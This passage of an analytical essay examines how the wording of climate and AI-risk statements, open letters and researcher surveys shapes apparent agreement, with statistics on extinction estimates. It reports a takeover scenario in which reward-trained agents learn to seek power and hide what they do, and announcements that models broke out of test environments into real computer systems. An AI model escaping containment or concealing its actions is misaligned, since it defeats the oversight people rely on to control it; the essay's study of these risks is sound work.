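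Papers can also understate their authors' doubts. The astrophysicist Nir Shaviv, whose papers the volunteers had rated as endorsing the consensus, said he could not state his doubts more explicitly "because of the refereeing". If other sceptics also held back, a count of papers would miss their dissent.

*Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (Lynas and colleagues, 2021) counts papers that take no position as part of the consensus, whereas Legates and his co-authors did not. The researchers drew a random sample of 3,000 from 88,125 climate papers published since 2012, found four that were sceptical of human-caused warming, and concluded that the consensus exceeds 99 percent. A random sample of this size is ample, although the Independent Institute, an American free-market think tank, objected that they had examined "a mere 3,000 papers". Four in 3,000 implies, with 95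 percent confidence, that between about 0.04 and 0.34 percent of all the papers are sceptical. The study shows that open dissent is very rare in journals, but not how much of the warming researchers attribute to people when their papers take no position.

### Asking for the share

Monckton also argued that counting how many scientists hold a view has no place in science. Lynas and colleagues agree that a consensus does not, strictly speaking, prove anything about the physical world. But whether scientists agree is a separate question, and the obvious way to answer it is to ask them. A survey also lets them give opinions that a referee might have made them remove from a paper.

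In a survey published in 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman asked Earth scientists whether human activity was a "significant contributing factor" in changing global temperatures. According to Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*, 97.4 percent of actively publishing climate scientists, a group of fewer than 80 people, agreed. The wording matters here too, because a factor can be significant without causing half of the change.

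In spring 2012 the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL and several outside scientists ran a survey with more detailed questions. They contacted about 6,550 people who study climate change, and 1,868 responded. PBL (2015) explains that they included about 200 people who had signed public statements against mainstream climate science, to represent the main criticisms. People from this group made up almost 5 percent of the respondents. In one question, they asked what fraction of the warming since the mid-twentieth century was due to the human-caused increase in greenhouse gases. Skeptical Science's *Survey confirms scientific consensus on human-caused global warming* reports that some respondents complained that the survey favoured the alarmists, but more thought it favoured the sceptics.

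*Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming* (Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of a survey. About half of the respondents had published more than ten peer-reviewed papers on climate, and 90 percent of that group said greenhouse gases from human activity were the dominant driver of recent warming. Agreement was lower among respondents with less expertise.

The blog post *The 97% consensus of climate scientists is only 47%* (Fabius Maximus, 2015) got its much lower figure from the same survey by counting only respondents who attributed more than half of the warming to greenhouse gases and were at least 95 percent sure of it. Requiring that certainty makes the claim stronger, so support was bound to fall. When the scientists answered in 2012, the IPCC rated the claim "very likely", meaning a probability above 90 percent. A respondent who was 92 percent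 sure therefore agreed with the IPCC but would not be counted in the 47 percent.

Mark Bahner, the reader who had counted the levels for Henderson, called Cook's study "junk" but rejected the idea that hardly any scientists accept the stronger claim. On Econlib, he gave figures from a 2014 survey of the American Meteorological Society for climate specialists who publish in the field. Of these, 98 to 99 percent thought the world was warming, 85 to 93 percent thought people were an important cause, and 75 percent accepted the strongest claim, that the warming of the past 150 years was mostly human. Support fell as the claims got stronger, which is consistent with the entailment rule.

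In 2019, ten years after his first survey, Doran and his colleagues invited 10,929 Earth scientists to take part in a second, and 2,780 did. They confirmed 153 respondents as climate experts by checking publication records instead of relying on how people described themselves. In *Consensus revisited*, Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021) report that 151 of the 153 experts (98.7 percent) said the Earth was warming "mostly because of human activity", including everyone who had published at least twenty climate papers in the previous five years. SciTechDaily's *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved* adds that agreement among meteorologists rose from 64 percent in the first survey to 91 percent in the second.

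Three quarters of the invited scientists did not answer. Cook also co-authored both this survey and the Dutch one, so the evidence is less independent than the number of studies suggests. Still, "mostly" rules out any human share below half, which "significant" allows. If the 97 percent figure had hidden wide disagreement about that share, asking about "mostly" should have revealed it. The critics were right that Cook's abstracts could not establish agreement on the stronger claim, but most of the specialists who answered the detailed question accepted it. Surveys can similarly ask AI researchers who think extinction from AI is possible how probable they think it is.

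## AI statements that claim more than the 2023 sentence

Under the entailment rule, adding content to a claim can never increase its support. The rule can't be used to compare the extinction statement with the other AI texts in this section, because none of them entails the statement. The rule also concerns belief, so it applies to signatures only if people sign what they believe. The signature counts of two AI petitions from spring 2023 therefore don't contradict the rule, though they may seem to. More than 350 people had signed the extinction statement by the day of its launch, whereas a longer and more demanding letter collected over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. Researchers and campaigners have since published texts that add a ban, a date or a percentage.

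### Signing a letter and disagreeing with it

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the longer letter in March 2023. The institute asked for a six-month pause in training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) quotes the letter's main reasons. The institute wrote that AI laboratories were in "an out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It argued that developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

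Struckman and Kupiec, two students at MIT, wanted to know whether the signatories agreed with all this. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought a pause was unrealistic or the wrong step.

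Few seem to have shared the letter's worst fears either. Struckman and Kupiec write that no "large majority" envisioned the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. That could still mean a small majority did, but they add that only "a few" shared the letter's focus on existential danger. The others worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, or the power of a handful of companies.

Some respondents rejected most of what they had signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter's request and its reasons were both wrong. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not want OpenAI or any other company "to stop doing what it's doing", although the letter asked companies to stop part of that work. James Koppel, by contrast, thought nobody could safely develop systems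 more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1 percent chance of eradicating humankind was enough reason not to develop them.

The respondents signed the pause letter because they expected it to have useful effects. Baeza-Yates thought the prominent names would give it public impact. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, and Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Every respondent thought AI was developing too fast. Vardi signed despite knowing what the letter said, whereas Bruce Schneier signed the extinction statement because he misread it.

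Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, described how he decided: "You weigh it up." He signed because he agreed with the letter's sentiment on average. This way of deciding makes a large difference to the number of signatures. Suppose a letter makes ten claims, and each reader has a 70 percent chance of accepting any one of them, independently of the others. If people sign only when they accept all ten, the share who sign is

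0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

If they sign when they accept at least six, the share is

Σ (k = 6 to 10) C(10, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.85

So 3 percent of readers sign in the first case and 85 percent in the second. But a signature in the second case doesn't show that the person accepts any particular claim in the letter, so a long letter can gather many names without making clear what each signer believes. A single sentence with one main claim is easier to interpret in this respect because signers have less to average.

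Only about a quarter of the emails led to a contribution, and the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. They were also early signatories, many of whom the institute had approached personally, so they can't represent all 50,000 signatories. Still, a few cases like Vardi's show that some people sign texts they don't believe, and the entailment rule doesn't apply to such signatures.

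### A ban that ends with a consensus

The Future of Life Institute published a much shorter text on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the work. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

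AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports that more than 700 people had signed at the launch. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had also signed the 2023 extinction statement. Other signatories were Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, Prince Harry and several Nobel laureates. Hardin lists dozens of prominent signatories, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all of whom had signed the 2023 statement. They probably had not signed this one, since the institute would very likely have included their names if they had.

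Signatories disagreed about whether the statement calls for a ban. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said "experts want to ban it". Both readings are possible, because a rule against building superintelligence until it is shown to be safe is a ban until then. Tegmark also said that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". In the institute's poll, 5 percent supported the current state of unregulated development, so his figure counts everyone who didn't choose that answer. On the question closest to the statement, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

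The statement calls for far more than the extinction statement does, but it commits a signatory to very few facts. It gives no probability and doesn't mention extinction. Someone can sign because they fear for jobs, civil liberties or human dignity, all of which appear in Hardin's list of concerns. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that would "groom our kids" and serve advertisements. Even a person who thinks superintelligence is impossible could sign, since banning something nobody can build would do little harm. Signatories can hardly avoid accepting one claim, that scientists do not yet agree that developers can build superintelligence safely. Many opponents of a ban would accept that too, and would dispute only whether developers should have to wait for agreement.

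Science academies cited agreement among scientists as a reason for governments to act on climate change, so doubters could try to delay action by disputing that agreement. Under the superintelligence statement, disagreement keeps the ban in place. If consensus required 90 percent of experts to agree, any 11 in 100 could prevent the ban from being lifted. The statement doesn't set a threshold or specify who counts as an expert. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that want to build it. They have a financial interest in the result, but excluding them would leave out much of the expertise.

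The proposition experts would have to agree on is also ambiguous. An expert might believe that a safe method exists but doubt that a company in a hurry would follow it, and so not agree that developers will in fact proceed safely. Experts would also have less direct evidence than the IPCC, which took 18 years to get from a "discernible" human influence to "extremely likely" that people had caused most of the warming, with a longer temperature record each time. Under a ban, they would have no superintelligent system to observe and would have to rely on theory and on tests of weaker systems. Supporters can answer that caution requires this when a failed test could be irreversible, though opponents can object that a condition nobody knows how to meet makes the ban permanent.

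### September 2026: numbers and dates

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also claimed that AI developers sincerely believe their technology could kill everyone before the decade ends, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

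That claim has a date and an outcome, but it is about what AI developers believe, so it would be true even if the belief they held were mistaken. The word "could" also leaves the probability open, so the claim covers developers who put the risk at 1 percent and those who put it at 50 percent. Coxon was in some position to report his colleagues' views, and he told Axios that he left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

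Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's own estimate of the risk as ">10% within the next decade". This estimate claims much more than the extinction statement does. An expert who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can sign the statement but must reject Hubinger's estimate, as must anyone who thinks the danger is fifty years away.

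Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning, but his number covers a longer period. If the risk were the same every year, 10 percent over ten years would mean about 4 percent by the end of 2030:

1 − 0.9⁰·⁴³ ≈ 0.04

The exponent is the 4.3 years from September 2026 to the end of 2030, divided by ten. The real risk may well rise as AI systems improve, and the figure for 2030 would then be lower.

Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Stanciuc's paraphrase, that the company "is not on a path to finding one", is a stronger claim, because a company can be on track without this being clear.

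Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a similar number later that month in a video for the non-profit Palisade Research. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that he put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 percent or more, without giving a date, and called this "ridiculously high". Anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of a risk above 10 percent within a decade must also accept Nanda's, because the risk of extinction at any time is at least as high as the risk within a decade.

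*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the extinction statement and then gives the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's stronger view that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It notes that senior researchers widely endorsed the extinction statement, but their endorsement doesn't extend to the institute's view. It also quotes two estimates from Hinton, both compatible with his signing the 2023 sentence. He once said that he would tell governments there was a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and in April 2024 he said that he actually thought the existential threat was above 50 percent.

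### What Paul Christiano wrote

Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training AI systems on human feedback, and later led safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On 9 September he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw "a meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In a footnote he put this risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He described the figures as subjective beliefs that show roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and did not claim to have a model that produces precise estimates.

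Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presented this as support for Coxon. But Christiano wrote about loss of control, which does not entail extinction. He added that "most people could die" if people permanently lost control of a superintelligence, but most people is not everyone. His estimate implies a 7.5 percent risk of extinction over three years if half of such cases would end in extinction, and 1.5 percent if a tenth would.

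Christiano also described how it might happen. First, AI systems take over AI research. OpenAI had predicted that this might be possible within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could take several months to several years. The automated researchers then improve the systems that do the research, and within six months this could produce more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. Meanwhile, developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to seek power and hide what they do. As evidence, he pointed to announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

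A critic can dispute each step, which Cristianini could not do with the extinction statement in 2023. The second step would fail if AI systems automated AI research but progress stayed at its old pace, for instance because computing power ran short. Christiano acknowledged that the evidence for that step was "very uncertain".

Two months later he told an interviewer that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), presented the comparison as an estimate. His September figure of 4 percent already fits the comparison if one measures by ratios, as people often do with small probabilities, because 4 percent is four times 1 percent and 10 percent is 2.5 times 4 percent. He may still have become more worried, since he cited hundreds of new mathematical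 results from AI systems as reasons for concern.

In a lecture in Toronto that month, Christiano also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The headline of Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, extends this to every reader. The claim requires only that an AI accident be more likely than any other single cause of death, such as heart disease, so its probability could be below one half.

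### The Pentagon's answer

Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, dismissed Coxon's warning at a defence conference on 10 September. He said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He thought many fears, including fear of data centres and of change in general, had "coalesced in one well-written tweet", according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

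Coxon had given a date, so Michael could have answered that nothing of the kind would happen by 2030, but the report of his remarks contains no such forecast and no probability. He explained why people find the warning convincing, which doesn't show that it is wrong. He also said that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could mitigate the harms, so he was disagreeing about remedies as much as about the danger. Michael was in a dispute with Anthropic because he had helped lead failed negotiations over the military's use of its models. That dispute is a reason to examine his argument closely, but it doesn't refute it.

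### Opposite outlooks, one accusation

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, although the company warns that such AI could "concentrate power and escape human control". They accuse it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and of lobbying for regulation that serves its interests, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

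These are specific criticisms of a named company, and readers can check some of them, such as whether it weakened its pledges. The signatories nevertheless hold opposing views of AI. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, signed, as did the founders of groups that campaign for a pause. Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of developing AI faster who is known online as Beff Jezos, also signed. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also names Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face.

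They could agree because the statement describes what Anthropic warns of but leaves open whether the warning is true. Someone who believes the warning can condemn the company for creating the danger, and someone who thinks it exaggerated can condemn the company for using it to win customers and favourable laws. The statement also doesn't include a claim that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, so a signatory could think it the most careful of the leading companies and still deny that it is safe. Shortly before Coxon's resignation, Anthropic had said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

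The statement therefore contains many details about one company but few about AI. A drafter can add content without losing the support of people who disagree about the main question, as long as that content is about something else.

### Who signed, and how

The table gives each text's answers to the six questions. The extinction statement named only an outcome, extinction, and a cause, AI.

| | Pause letter (2023) | Superintelligence statement (2025) | Hubinger (2026) | Christiano (September 2026) | Statement on Anthropic (2026) |
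|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens? | A race to build AI nobody can reliably control | Not stated | All humans die | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | A company races to build AI that could escape control |
| How likely is it? | No figure | No figure | Above 10% | 4%; 15% | No figure |
| By when? | Already under way | No date | Within a decade | One year; three years | Race under way; no date for the harm |
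| Through what cause? | Competition between laboratories | Superintelligence | AI, with no mechanism | Automated research and reward-seeking agents | Self-improving AI |
| On what evidence? | Developers don't understand their systems | None | No plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Recent incidents and forecasts | The company's warnings and conduct |
| What finding would show it false? | None named | None named, though two conditions would end the ban | None named | None named, but slow progress after automation would count against it | None named, but unchanged pledges would refute one claim |
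| Who backed it? | Over 50,000, including AI researchers | Over 50,000, including politicians and clergy | One researcher, in his own words | One board member, in his own words | Over 1,000, including opponents and advocates of faster AI |
| How did people join? | Invitation, then open to all | Open to all after launch | Does not apply | Does not apply | Open form |

The numbers of signatures in this table are not comparable. The Center for AI Safety invited the first signatories of the extinction statement, whereas anyone could sign the superintelligence statement. The superintelligence statement had more than 700 signatories at its launch. The Future of Life Institute counted over 15,000 later the same day, and the Center for AI Safety later reported more than 50,000 in a newsletter. The text did not change, so the growth reflects publicity and easy access. Checks on the signatures may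 also have varied. On an internet forum, in *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) guessed that the total included names from Eko, a second site that seemed to check signatures less strictly.

Between 2023 and 2025, these statements gained signatures from religious leaders and politicians of both American parties, and apparently lost those of the heads of the leading AI companies. The company heads may not have changed their minds about the risk. The priority they endorsed in 2023 required nothing specific of them, whereas a ban on superintelligence would prohibit what their companies were trying to build. In March 2026, dozens of organisations, including trade unions and Christian groups, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on keeping humans in charge of AI.

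In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and "pace the frontier", though the word "pace" does not specify a speed. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed. Both companies released new models that month, although OpenAI held back a more powerful one. Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing was "don't speed up a lot".

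## How AI researchers' agreement changes with the wording of the question

The signatures on the extinction statement don't show what other AI researchers believe, but a survey can if enough people answer. Some survey teams have asked researchers how probable extinction is, while others have asked whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks or what worries them most. The answers can seem contradictory. In one sample, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while in another, 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry.

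### Worth worrying about, but overstated

The 78 percent comes from a small survey. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (10 percent) answered. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent did research on AI safety. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives five of the statements, the share of all respondents who agreed, and the average rating in each group.

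| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
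| "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Field's abstract rounds the top figure to 78 percent. "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

The two shares, 77 and 43 percent, add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate those risks (assuming everyone rated both statements). These views are consistent, because someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent can want colleagues to take it seriously and also think that people who say 50 percent are exaggerating.

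The statement about concern also asserts little. Like the extinction statement, it is prescriptive and gives no probability or date. It doesn't say how concerned researchers should be, and "catastrophic" may or may not include extinction. Academics alone gave the statement an average of 3.95, so the few safety researchers in the sample don't explain the high agreement. Safety researchers firmly denied that people overstate the risks, while academics and people in industry leaned towards agreeing that they do.

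Field also tested how well the respondents knew the arguments. One of these is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent of them had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the least concerned people were the least familiar with such ideas. Field suspects that unfamiliarity lowers concern. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so concern could instead lead to familiarity.

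### One worry each

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a survey they ran in June and July 2024. They invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 percent of the number invited. The response rate they report, 7.6 percent, is higher because it counts everyone who started the survey.

AI researchers answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The 3,718 answers were then sorted into about fifty categories, with up to three for each answer. The most common was malicious use, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the impact on jobs (7.1). Existential risk was mentioned in 3.4 percent of answers, or by roughly 130 people.

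This doesn't conflict with Field's result. A person can have only one greatest worry, so a question about it divides respondents among many answers. Most homeowners, asked for their greatest worry about their house, would probably mention the mortgage, the roof or the damp, and few would mention fire, but nearly all would still agree that houses should have smoke alarms. Almost nine in ten researchers didn't mention malicious use either, but that doesn't mean they don't care about it.

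Comparison with an earlier survey shows how much the form of the question matters. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. For each of the eleven scenarios, including a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals, more than 30 percent chose one of those two ratings. Less than a year later, 8.8 percent of the researchers in O'Donovan's survey named misinformation as their greatest worry. The samples differ, but most of the tenfold gap on misinformation must come from asking for one worry instead of a rating.

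Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the title's question with "our survey suggests not". The survey supports the narrower conclusion that few researchers put this threat first. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, also cautions that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story", because another 4.0 percent worried about aligning or controlling AI. A further 2.0 percent mentioned superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1.0 percent mentioned human disempowerment. These four categories would total only about 10 percent even if no answer fell into more than one. Some who fear malicious use may have engineered pathogens in mind, but Karanam notes that few described a specific case.

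An advantage of an open question is that it doesn't suggest extinction to respondents. For this reason, O'Donovan and colleagues distrust surveys that ask researchers for the probability of a catastrophe, and think such surveys hide how uncertain and varied opinions are. They also conclude from their own results that researchers see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. The answers don't fully support that conclusion, since a researcher can worry most about fraud today and still expect superintelligence in twenty years. Better evidence for a calm outlook is that 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, while 9 percent thought the risks were greater.

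### Three wordings of the extinction question

AI Impacts asked for probabilities in a survey sent to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Of these, 2,778 took part, a response rate of about 15 percent. The survey is three years old, but it is still one of the few to put several versions of the same question to random parts of a large sample. Its three extinction questions, printed in full in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause and the deadline.

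| Version | Cause | Deadline | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Century | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Extinction within a century would also count as extinction under the general version of the question, so the probability given for the century version should be no higher than for the general one. The answers are consistent with this, as 41 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent for the century version and 47 percent did so for the general version.

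The median probability for the loss-of-control version was twice as high as for extinction from AI in general. But extinction because people can't control AI is one way for AI to cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than the general case. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters in Istanbul made the same kind of error, and here too the added detail may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

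The effect is smaller than the medians suggest, however. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a small shift in responses can double the median. On the general version, just under half of respondents (47 percent) gave a probability of 10 percent or more, and the median was 5 percent. On the loss-of-control version, just over half (51 percent) did, and the median was 10 percent. A difference of four percentage points could be chance in samples of this size, although the 2022 survey produced the same two medians.

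All three questions also cover permanent disempowerment, which could leave billions of people alive, so each respondent's probability of extinction alone must be the same or lower. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines that followed in January 2024, which said that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. AI Impacts concedes that this simplification can mislead. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments, which AI Impacts takes as some evidence that respondents put only a small part of the probability on literal extinction.

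Individual answers also varied widely around the median. Nearly all participants answered another question by dividing 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues report a median of 5 percent for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" and a mean of 9 percent, which is higher because some people gave very large numbers. Of the participants, 58 percent gave this outcome a probability of at least 5 percent, and 38 percent gave it at least 10 percent.

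Sixty-eight percent of the participants thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad one. In a separate question, 55 percent attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. As in Field's survey, many researchers seem to think both that the risk is real and that others exaggerate it.

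### What the critics objected to

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required people to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. The question with five outcomes does require that assumption, but the three extinction questions do not, so someone who thinks such machines are impossible could have answered zero.

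Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey because it asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Cristianini had made much the same criticism of the 2023 statement. Two researchers who both answer 5 percent may be thinking of different events, in which case their matching answers are little evidence of what either expects. But a question that specified a mechanism would leave out every other route to extinction.

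A third complaint was that AI Impacts had not invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics, as Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out. Others noted that the group had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity, and suspected that the money had influenced the questions.

AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that it paid participants $50. It also reports that 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so people who object to questions about extinction did not drop out in large numbers on seeing them. Among participants who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than people, the median was also 5 percent, so the result doesn't seem to come only from people already worried about AI.

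This answers the charge of bias well, but it strengthens another of Dietterich's objections, that most respondents don't carry out a careful risk analysis. If people who can hardly remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, 5 percent may be what many people say when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

One experiment suggests that such numbers can be very unstable. Its organisers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the probability of human extinction as "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when people answered in percent. AI Impacts points out that someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1 percent than 5, and says it knows of no other study with this result. It still advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

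### When worried people choose the subject

In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 percent, and none answered below 5 percent. In the AI Impacts survey, the median was 5 percent for a similar outcome by a later date.

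People who think the risk is tiny rarely make a career of studying it, and this alone can produce a large gap between the estimates of safety researchers and those of researchers overall. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 2 percent and the other 100 put it at 30 percent. If 1 percent of the first group and half of the second go into AI safety, the field will have 9 people from the first group and 50 from the second. The median estimate will be 30 percent among those 59 people, compared with 2 percent among all 1,000.

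Selection doesn't show that the safety leaders are wrong. They have presumably thought about the question for longer than most published machine learning researchers, and they answered more than two years later, after much progress in AI. In climate science, too, agreement that people caused most of the warming rises with expertise. But people become climate scientists for many reasons, such as an interest in oceans or weather, whereas many people enter AI safety because they already think the danger is large. That makes it harder to tell whether the safety leaders' higher estimates come from knowledge or from selection.

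Some of the gap may also come from wording. AI Impacts asked about disempowerment as severe as extinction, while the summit's organisers asked only about permanent disempowerment. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

The same caution applies to forecasters who volunteer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group made up roughly of junior AI professionals. Three quarters of them saw more than a 10 percent chance of highly advanced AI leading to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, about twice the share in the AI Impacts survey. Epoch AI notes that such views are common in the AI safety community.

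### The 2023 sentence as a poll question

Some pollsters have used the extinction statement itself as their question, so the wording stays the same and only the respondents and date change. Kestin and Soares (2026) report three such polls, including their own, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

| Who answered | When | Number | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voters | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
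| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | 273 | About 40% |
| Audience at a Harvard book talk, before it began | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |
| The same audience afterwards | March 2026 | 89 | 96% |

Agreement with the same 22 words ranged from about 40 to 96 percent. The voters were a nationally representative sample, while the people at the talk had chosen to attend an evening event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk and was one of the study's two authors. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated the discussion and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and the two authors compared the answers of the 89 who completed the survey both before and after. They acknowledge that people who had just heard the talk may have felt some pressure to report more concern.

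The audience also estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed without much outside interference. The median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range before the talk and the 60 to 80 percent range afterwards. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 answered an almost identical question without that assumption, and their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16 percent.

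Before the talk, 43 percent of the audience put the risk below 40 percent, but only 7 percent did not agree with the extinction statement. So at least 36 percent of the audience agreed with the statement while putting the risk below 40 percent. People who agreed with it gave a wide range of estimates, even though most of the audience thought extinction or something like it was fairly likely.

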